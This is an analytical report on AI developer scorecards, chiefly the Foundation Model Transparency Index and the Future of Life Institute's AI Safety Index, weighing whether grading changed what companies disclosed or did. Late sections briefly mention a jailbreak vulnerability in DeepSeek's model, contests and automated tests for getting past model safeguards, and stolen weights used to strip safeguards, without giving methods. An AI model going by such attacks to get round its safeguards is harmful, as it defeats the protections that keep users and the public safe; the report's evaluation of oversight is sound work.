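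The Wisconsin hospitals responded to their public report without losing patients, so a technology scorecard might work even if few people switch messaging apps over a grade. But the hospitals' neighbours had found the report in their newspaper, so a scorecard may still need customers or peers to notice it. Hibbard and colleagues point out that a hospital with a declining reputation may struggle to recruit doctors and nurses. Technology companies also compete for engineers, who are more likely than ordinary customers to understand a security rating. None of these studies tested whether difficulty recruiting leads organisations to improve.

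The evidence on how competition affects firms' responses to ratings is inconsistent. Poorly rated polluters responded to their rivals' ratings only in more competitive industries, whereas the short-term effects in the American spam trial were larger in concentrated industries. A few large firms dominate search, mobile operating systems and social networking, and it would be unwise to predict their responses from either study.

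Several organisations now grade the same technology companies, which may weaken the pressure from each. *Expert Critics, Rankings, and Review Aggregators* (Sharkey, Hsu and Kovács, 2022) describes a similar shift in other markets, from a few expert critics to a mixture of critics, media rankings and review sites. A company with one bad grade and one good one can advertise the good one. Law schools could not do this as easily, because so many applicants and employers looked at a single ranking.

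The biggest difference between technology and the industries in which ratings worked is how far outsiders measured or checked the outcomes. Plants reported their own emissions, but under a law with inspections and fines. In Wisconsin, the state collected the hospital records and an outside firm adjusted them for patients' illnesses. Hospitals still had some influence over the results because they decide how to code each illness, and managers themselves complained that coding was inconsistent. Most technology scorecards rely on documents that companies write for the public, with no inspector to check them.

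Outside measurement wouldn't be enough on its own, because New York and Pennsylvania had it and surgeons there still began avoiding the sickest patients. The people measuring also have to check what a company could neglect in order to raise its score. For a scorecard on content removal, they would check the posts a platform left up as well as those it took down. For one on security, they would test products and systems that the company hadn't chosen for the test.

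## What AI developers disclosed when scored: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, grades AI developers on disclosure, not safety, so a company that published enough about a dangerous model could still score well. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. These averages are hard to compare because the researchers changed how they gathered information in 2024 and replaced or rewrote most of the indicators in 2025. The 2024 edition still offers the most direct evidence that a scorecard got AI developers to publish something new.

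### One hundred yes-or-no indicators

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, trained on a huge amount of data and used for many purposes. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) grades each company on one flagship model, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 32 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and 35 concern its distribution and use.

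To earn the point for one indicator, a company must disclose the type and number of chips it used to train its model. In the 2024 edition, Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For its newer Llama 4 model, it reported 7.38 million GPU hours on Nvidia H100 chips, where a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. The number of chips can't be calculated from that total, since 10,000 chips would reach it in about 31 days and 20,000 in about 15. The index gives no half marks, so Meta earned no point, although the total is arguably more useful than the number of chips.

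Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their differences. In 2023 they searched for public information and sent each company its draft scores before publication. All ten companies responded, and eight contested some of their scores. Since 2024, companies have also been able to add information at this stage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that these exchanges raised its scores by an average of 9.7 points, and that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Some of these gains came from corrections and clarifications, so they don't show how much new information the companies published.

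### What companies published for the 2024 edition

For the second edition, the researchers kept the 100 indicators but asked companies to report on each one themselves. Fourteen of the 19 companies they contacted did so. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average company released new information on 16.6 indicators. These disclosures accounted for 14.2 points of the 21-point rise in the average score.

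The other seven points or so had different causes. Six companies joined the index and two left, and five of the eight that stayed had a different flagship model. The 2023 scores were probably also somewhat too low because the search missed some public information. When the researchers later tested an AI agent alongside their own search, it found relevant material they had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company, though not all of it would have earned a point.

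The new information is stronger evidence of the index's effect than a rising score, because the companies published it in response to a specific request, mostly under the index's own headings. A scandal or an approaching law might have made them more willing to talk, but would hardly have led 14 companies to answer the same 100 questions within a few months. Customers also had some influence, since some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were.

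The 14 companies had also chosen to take part. Cohere and Inflection, which the researchers had graded in 2023, declined, so the figure of 16.6 describes only willing companies. Even among these, the response varied widely. Three companies submitted the same model as in 2023, which makes them the easiest to compare:

- AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75. About half of its 75 points came from new information, and it published its first model card, a standard summary of a model's properties, for the model in question.
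- Meta rose from 54 to 60.
- OpenAI rose from 48 to 49. Its one new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was inaccurate.

More of the new information concerned labour than any other subject. Many developers pay people to write or label training data, and seven indicators cover matters such as these workers' wages and location. The average score on the seven rose from 17% to 50%. Three companies stated that they used no outside workers, and without them the average was only 36%. The three must therefore have averaged

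(14 × 50 − 11 × 36) / 3 ≈ 101%,

which is full marks, allowing for rounding. A company could thus earn seven points with what amounts to one statement. That statement is useful to know, but it tells readers nothing about how other developers treat their workers. Of the companies that did use outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed their wages.

The disclosures on computing power were more substantial. Six companies revealed for the first time how much computation they had used to train their models, four revealed the energy and two the carbon emissions. Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, reported training on 1,024 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 GPU hours. These figures don't agree, because

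1,024 × 74 × 24 ≈ 1.82 million GPU hours,

twice the total that Writer gave. There may be an innocent explanation, such as half the chips standing idle. But the researchers award points for publishing a figure, and their method includes no check of the figure against a company's records.

In the 2024 edition, the eight companies also graded in 2023 scored only about a point more on average than the six newcomers. If companies had mainly been reacting to a bad grade, the eight should have been further ahead. The request for a report seems to have mattered more than the earlier grade, but the comparison is rough because the newcomers had also volunteered and could have read the first edition.

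Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from audits of facial recognition software. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' systems and found that they worked much less well for some groups of people than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested those systems and added two from companies that the first audit had left out. The original three had reduced their gaps considerably, while the two newcomers had gaps about as large as the original three had in 2017. The audits tested the systems themselves, but they covered only five companies, and the first three were not a random sample.

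The 2024 request achieved little on some subjects. The average score for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, and no company said how its users were spread across countries or industries. Companies also preferred the easier indicators in a group. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks, but only four published tests of the harm someone could do by misusing it. Some companies told the researchers they feared lawsuits over training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others didn't have the information, or found it hard to get lawyers, engineers and executives to agree to release it.

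### Why the average fell in 2025

Stanford's AI institute announced the third edition under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score had fallen by 17 points, mostly because the list of companies had changed. Five organisations, whose 2024 scores averaged about 63, left the index. Four joined, with an average score of 21.5: Alibaba and DeepSeek from China, the image generator Midjourney, and Elon Musk's xAI. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14.

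| | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine companies in both | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The changed list thus explains about 11 of the 17 points. The remaining six are an average of very different results. (Some of the scores below are calculated from the published changes.)

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 |
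|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Even these changes are not like for like, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from older ones. They made some indicators harder to meet. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of its model's abilities, but now had to list the abilities it had deliberately worked on in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and a company without a figure could earn the point by saying so and naming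 whoever had it.

All nine companies also had a new flagship model. In 2024 Mistral, a French developer, submitted a model whose weights it had published. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) In 2025 the researchers graded Mistral on a model with unpublished weights. Mistral also didn't write a report that year, so the researchers wrote one from public sources, as they did for Anthropic. Mistral's 37-point fall reflects all of these changes, as well as any subjects that Mistral stopped discussing.

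Some companies became more secretive about particular subjects. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the computation and energy it used, and the resulting emissions. It disclosed none of these for its 2025 model and referred readers to its suppliers' sustainability programmes instead. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. Meta's technical report for its 2024 model described the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent, but the company published no technical report for Llama 4.

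The older figures are still public, but these companies declined to publish the same facts about a newer model, which may have been more commercially sensitive. Answering the questions once did not lead AI21 Labs, at least, to keep disclosing the same facts.

Companies were also less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft wrote one in 2024 but declined in 2025. One company said its team was too busy. Companies also replied less often to Access Now's letters about the Ranking Digital Rights index after the first edition, so their early interest in a scorecard may be a poor guide to how they will respond later.

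Disclosure improved on one security matter, the protection of model weights from theft. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their weights, but an earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 edition, eight of 13 companies described their protective measures, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different sets of companies, so their figures don't measure the size of the improvement. The researchers also did not test whether the measures would prevent theft.

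### Large developers in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

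The earlier editions give this idea some support. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five narrowed from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon came last in 2023 with 12 points, and seven months later it scored 41. Meta fell from first place to the lower half of the table. Companies might behave this way if they were content with an average grade.

Large AI companies might also get middling scores without thinking about the ranking. They have the staff to write usage policies and other documents that earn points in the section on distribution and use, but they also face lawsuits over training data and fierce competition over computing power, which are good reasons to say little about what went into their models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points available for disclosing that information. xAI, which also builds some of the most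 capable models, seems to have been willing to finish last.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. If each had earned its points on indicators chosen at random, they would have matched on about

0.46 × 0.35 + 0.54 × 0.65 ≈ 51%.

Some of the extra agreement is expected because a few indicators are easy for every company and others are hard for nearly all. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

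IBM scored 95, so a large company can answer almost all of these questions. It earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, and it was the only company to disclose its licensed data sources. It also reported that the model cost about $10 million to build. Size or legal caution alone probably doesn't explain why the others scored near the middle.

But IBM's circumstances are different. Its model has only 8 billion parameters, so rivals could learn less from its details than from those of a leading model. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know about a model's data before they accept the legal risk of using it, and it markets its models as trustworthy. The next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to businesses. Amazon does too but scored only 39, so having business customers isn't enough to produce a high score. On the whole, IBM's result supports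 the view that incentives matter more than ability, but it doesn't show that Google or OpenAI could publish as much with no more harm to their business.

Stanford's AI institute, which houses the index, has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and say they didn't affect the scores. Google scored 41, which suggests that a partnership doesn't guarantee a good score.

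### Openness or effort?

In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Companies with little to hide may be more willing to write a report, but writing one also takes staff time and lets a company reveal facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its teams.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something the researchers could find for themselves, such as its terms of use or the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports met an average of 4.6 of the six (77%), and the others met 3.5 (58%), so the companies that wrote reports were probably more open to begin with. But this gap of 18 percentage points is smaller than the 29-point gap in total scores, so the reports themselves may also have had an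 effect. Six indicators and 13 companies are too few to estimate the size of any such effect.

The differences between subjects fit an effect of this kind. On 59% of the indicators about what went into a model, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. The share was 17% for indicators about the model itself and 22% for those about its use, subjects on which companies already publish more. Whether openness or effort produced a report may not matter much to someone who wants to know how the company trained its model, because much of the information would have stayed private without the report.

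Writing a report doesn't guarantee a company a good score, however. In their reports, Google stated that it did not publicly disclose the information for 30 indicators, and Amazon stated the same for 33. Anthropic scored higher than either company without writing a report, although it commented on the researchers' draft.

A company can also raise its score through effort without telling readers much. In 2025 the researchers gave companies a sample answer for every indicator, and nearly all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format. Writer earned full marks on the five indicators about usage data, although neither it nor any other company published detailed figures on how much people used its model. Writer had explained that it lacked such data from the businesses that use its models, and it presumably earned some of those points under the new rule for missing information, which may be fair.

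No 2026 edition had appeared by 13 October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 results as the latest. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise in the next edition because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. If those scores rise, the law will be a more likely cause than the index.

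## Expert grades for AI developers: the AI Safety Index and similar ratings

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to judge how well AI developers manage the dangers of their models, as well as how much they reveal. Since the first edition in December 2024, several companies have published a document the institute had requested or answered its questions. Over the same period, four leading companies have weakened promises to stop work if their models became too dangerous.

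### From evidence to grades

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather evidence on the index's 37 indicators from company documents, research papers, news reports, other organisations' test results and a 35-question survey emailed to every company. For the July 2026 edition, they sent the survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The seven reviewers then graded the companies across six domains, with each reviewer covering the domains closest to their own field.

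The reviewers choose their own weights, but the institute gives them a written standard for each grade. One domain, existential safety, covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. An A in this domain requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, and an F means the company has no credible strategy.

The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. In July 2026 Anthropic got a C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. From these letters alone, its overall score would be

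(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55.

The published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the exact scores behind the letter grades. All six domains count equally, although governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. A governance indicator therefore has, on average, two and a half times the influence of an information-sharing indicator.

A single reviewer can also make a visible difference. Suppose that four reviewers grade a domain (the number is invented) and one of them gives a company a B instead of a C. The company's overall score rises by

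1 / (4 × 6) ≈ 0.04.

### Grades since December 2024

The July 2026 edition is the latest on the institute's website. The number of companies, indicators and reviewers has changed every time:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Best overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | C |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | C+ |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | C+ |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | C+ |

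Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies, and press reports at the time noted that Meta got an F. The next three editions produced these results:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
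| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

Many of these changes are too small to interpret. Anthropic's three scores lie within 0.03 points of each other, a smaller difference than the single reviewer in the example could cause. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 when its score dropped by 0.03, and the institute's report lists the new grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The average score of the seven companies in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47.

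Changes to the panel may explain some of the larger swings. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute admitted that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. By December it had added Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and reviewers had a guide to Chinese regulation. In that edition Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65. It's doubtful that both companies became that much safer in five months. But DeepSeek then lost most of its gain, even though Zeng was still on the panel and reviewers still had the guide.

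The last two editions are the easiest to compare. The institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on safety incidents and military use, to the current harms domain. In the five domains with unchanged indicators, Meta's grade rose in four and xAI's fell in four. A few changes on the panel are unlikely to have produced such a consistent pattern.

### What companies did when asked

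Starting in July 2025, each edition lists improvements that a company could make, often with modest effort. Readers can use these lists to check whether companies did what the institute asked, regardless of how their scores changed.

| Request in July 2025 | Companies asked | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic had published one |
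| Publish a safety framework, or strengthen a draft | xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | xAI had published one |
| Do more risk assessment and publish the results | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meta had done more; xAI's tests had large gaps; Z.ai and DeepSeek offered little |
| Publish a concrete plan for controlling AI at or above human level | All seven | None had a plan that reviewers found credible |

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report dangers and how the company will protect them. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, which it did after press reports about clauses that stopped people from criticising the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, Anthropic had by that autumn shared more details with the institute and promised a public version soon. Anthropic had published its policy by early 2026.

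Anthropic's whistleblower policy is the best evidence that the index led a company to publish something. The institute made a specific request, and Anthropic promised to meet it and later did. But Anthropic had endorsed a California bill with whistleblower protections in September 2025, so it may have been preparing a policy anyway.

Google DeepMind and Meta described their policies in the survey instead, and the institute published their answers. The institute rated the quality of each company's policy on 29 points, including whom it protects and how investigations work. Google scored 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as Anthropic (5.7) and slightly above OpenAI (5.4), though Google had no public whistleblowing policy. Meta scored 4.7. None of the nine companies showed that it regularly measured how well its whistleblowing system worked.

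Meta also shows that a decent policy may mean little in practice. It was enforcing an agreement that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from criticising the company, and she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade because of such cases.

The institute's requests about external testing achieved less. In July 2025 it asked Google DeepMind to invest more in outside tests of its models and to disclose more about those tests. In December it asked the company to avoid hand-picking and paying its outside evaluators. In July 2026 the reviewers still found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid outside testers, and that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

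OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests related to its internal use of a model. It admitted that outsiders finished testing only after a period of "broad internal use". In response, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins.

In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to run a trial with human participants to test whether its flagship model would help someone carry out a biological attack. In July 2026, none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute examined.

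### Survey answers

The survey responses are probably the clearest result of the index, since no law required companies to fill in the institute's questionnaire. Three of seven companies (43%) answered for July 2025, five of eight (63%) for December 2025 and five of nine (56%) for July 2026. The percentage fell in July 2026 because the institute added Mistral, which didn't answer.

Cumming (2025) called the responses "a win for transparency" in the press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and wrote that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". But OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already answered in July, so only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new in December.

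The December edition asked Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the survey. Meta did so the next time, but the other two didn't. For the first time, xAI didn't respond.

Companies may have answered partly to raise their scores, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators on information sharing. Some answers were also incomplete. Z.ai, for example, skipped the questions on whistleblowing. The survey still revealed information about Google's and Meta's policies that neither company had published.

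In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, whereas they had shown little or no interest in early editions. Like EFF's claims about its own ratings, this claim comes from the survey's publisher, and Axios gives no example of a decision that the survey changed.

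Bad publicity did not have a consistent effect either. In the Fortune article *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades in the December edition. By July 2026, Meta's score had risen by 0.22, while DeepSeek's had fallen by 0.55 and xAI's by 0.52. Other events may explain the difference. Reviewers noticed that Meta took AI risks more seriously after a change of leadership, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

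### Four companies weaken their pause pledges

The strictest promise a developer can make in its safety framework is to pause development until adequate safeguards are ready. The July 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises.

Anthropic had once committed to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced this with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta also retreated.

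If every developer makes its pause depend on the others, none of them has to stop first, although a company could make a serious argument that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had each voiced support for the option of a joint slowdown or pause. The institute objects that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

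The index didn't prevent this retreat, and it's hard to see the retreat in the grades. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although the company had dropped its unconditional pledge in between. All four companies had a higher grade in this domain in July 2026 than a year earlier:

| Safety frameworks | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
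| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |

Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. These improvements seem to have outweighed the loss of the pledge, although one reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also made restoring the pledge its first recommendation to the company. The comparison with July 2025 is rough because the evidence in this domain then came from an assessment by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, while in 2026 the institute's own reviewers did all the scoring.

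The institute also had little success asking companies to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones. It made this recommendation to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in December 2025 and again in July 2026. When a threshold is vague, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed it, and the company can more easily decide that it hasn't.

Companies' political conduct also changed little. In December 2025 the institute asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws on AI safety. Seven months later, reviewers described Google as "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's law and for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month.

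The number of safety papers comes closer to measuring what companies do, though it doesn't measure the papers' quality. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together published 39 papers on technical safety in 2024 and 39 in 2025, the first full year after the index appeared. Anthropic's total rose from 11 to 20, while the other three companies' combined total fell from 28 to 19. The four published 23 in the first five months of 2026, a faster rate. These figures give no evidence that grading the companies led all of them to do more research in its first full year.

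### State laws and the EU code

Several laws were pushing companies to publish the same things. The institute itself writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in Europe and the United States approached.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. One of the code's examples of a healthy risk culture is publishing a whistleblowing policy on the company's website, which the institute had asked four companies to do. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 protect employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. They also require developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and monthly updates on the investigation. New York enacted its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, according to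 the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025).

Meta's survey response suggests that the state laws influenced the company more than the index did. Meta said it was developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risks. The California and Illinois laws use the same phrase. Meta may have described its plans because the institute asked, but it seems to have based them on the laws.

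The pattern of safety frameworks is harder to interpret. The five companies with published frameworks belong to American groups, and the four without are Chinese or French. The institute grades them all, so its grades alone can't explain the difference. California's law may not fully explain it either, because several of the five already had a framework or a draft in July 2025, when the law was still a bill. Mistral is based in the EU and has no framework, so being subject to a law doesn't guarantee that a company will publish one.

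Requests that no law supports are a better test of the index itself. The institute points out that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover strategies for existential risk. Companies made little progress on these strategies. OpenAI's grade for existential safety rose from F to D+ within a year, but reviewers still found that it had "no explicit safety strategy". They graded OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Without a law behind it, the index got companies to answer a questionnaire but not to produce a credible plan, which is much harder.

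### Objections to the index

The institute isn't a neutral grader. As Axios notes, it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute also chooses the indicators. One records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could oppose such a ban and still run its laboratories carefully.

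The Future of Life Institute responds that it leaves the grading to independent experts without conflicts of interest. For this reason, it chose mainly academics rather than people from industry for the first edition. This protects the grades from the companies' influence, but the reviewers may still share a view about how dangerous AI is. A panel that included less worried experts would be more convincing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagree.

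The institute's interest in existential risk affects the companies' grades more than their ranking. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would score about 2.8 on the July 2026 letter grades, OpenAI 2.3, Google DeepMind 2.1 and Meta 1.3. The first four companies would stay in the same order.

A second objection is that reviewers have too much freedom to weigh the same evidence differently. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute acknowledges that flexible weights can make grades inconsistent, but it wants experts to emphasize what they think matters most. Grades from a fixed formula would be easier to reproduce, but companies could aim for the easiest points.

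One advantage of giving reviewers freedom, rather than a checklist, is that they can take a policy's quality into account. xAI published a safety framework between July and December 2025, which would have raised its score from zero to full marks if the only criterion had been whether a framework existed. Its grade in that domain instead stayed at D+ and then fell to D. Reviewers found that the framework named nobody with authority to act on it and didn't connect the company's thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

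The most basic weakness is that the institute can't verify what companies tell it. It tries to reduce this problem by using investigative journalism and outside test results. For current harms, reviewers gave xAI an F after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images, including of minors. They also weighed lawsuits over suicides that allegedly involved OpenAI's and Google's products. These reports and lawsuits are evidence about the companies' conduct, although lawsuits contain allegations and popular products attract more lawsuits. The institute admits that the outside benchmarks cover only part of the harm AI systems cause.

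Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can scrutinise an open model. The institute gives some credit for this, since its evidence sheets list open weights as a form of deep access for external researchers. But one of the current-harms indicators is whether companies stop customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is difficult once anyone can download it. The objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since a company can publish one whether or not it publishes its weights.

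### Narrower ratings

SaferAI grades companies only on risk management, which it divides into identifying, analysing and treating risks, and assigning responsibility for them. In 2025 it rated 12 companies and found weak or very weak practices at all of them, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, as in the AI Safety Index.

The two ratings share evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The institute included SaferAI's assessment in its index in July 2025, and in 2026 it still used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. A mistake by SaferAI could therefore raise or lower a company's grade in both ratings. SaferAI's narrow focus makes its grades easier to interpret, but they largely measure what companies promise in their frameworks.

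AI Lab Watch has also supplied evidence to the index. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the index's list of safety research up to July 2025, and the institute's staff added the later papers. A project that depends on one person can examine companies in great technical detail, but if that person stops updating it, the companies have little reason to prepare for its next grades.

Tracking specific promises leaves less room for opinion than grading does. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers pledged to write safety frameworks, and anyone can check whether a company has published one. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of those developers. The institute reminded it of the pledge in July 2025 and asked for a framework again in both later editions, but the company still hadn't published one by July 2026. Signing such commitments still slightly raised the grades of some companies without a framework.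 A tracker that counted only published documents would give no credit for signing, but it would count even a weak document.

Gray Swan's tracker tests the models themselves and doesn't use documents. A developer can improve its result only by changing how its model behaves, although the model may remain vulnerable to attacks that weren't tested. In July 2025 the AI Safety Index included similar evidence from a Gray Swan contest in attacking AI agents and a Cisco test of how easily automated attacks could get past a model's safeguards. By December the institute had dropped both and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit.

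That change makes it harder to track one of the institute's more useful requests. In July 2025 the institute told DeepSeek to fix, before its next release, an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" that let users get round its model's safeguards. Repeating the attack on the next model would have shown whether DeepSeek had fixed the vulnerability. In later editions, the institute reported that DeepSeek's models still performed poorly on safety benchmarks, but it did not report a repeat of the attack.

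### Protecting model weights

Even a careful outside grader can miss a lot about how well a company protects its model weights. Someone who steals the weights of an advanced model can run it without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. Theft could therefore undo many of the protections that earned the company good grades.

The AI Safety Index covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose, but not how much they spend on protecting the models' weights. A developer might test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still leave the weights poorly protected.

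The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies credit for describing how they protect their model weights, and the reviewers of the AI Safety Index credited Google DeepMind for a framework that matches its models to recommended levels of security. Companies could earn credit in both cases without anyone testing their security by trying to break in.

A detailed account of a company's defences could help attackers get past them, so full publication wouldn't solve the problem. An independent team could instead inspect the systems in confidence and publish only its conclusion. The public would then have to trust the inspectors, so it would matter who chose and paid them. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, but the institute's reviewers warn that such rules will matter only if the authorities enforce them rigorously.
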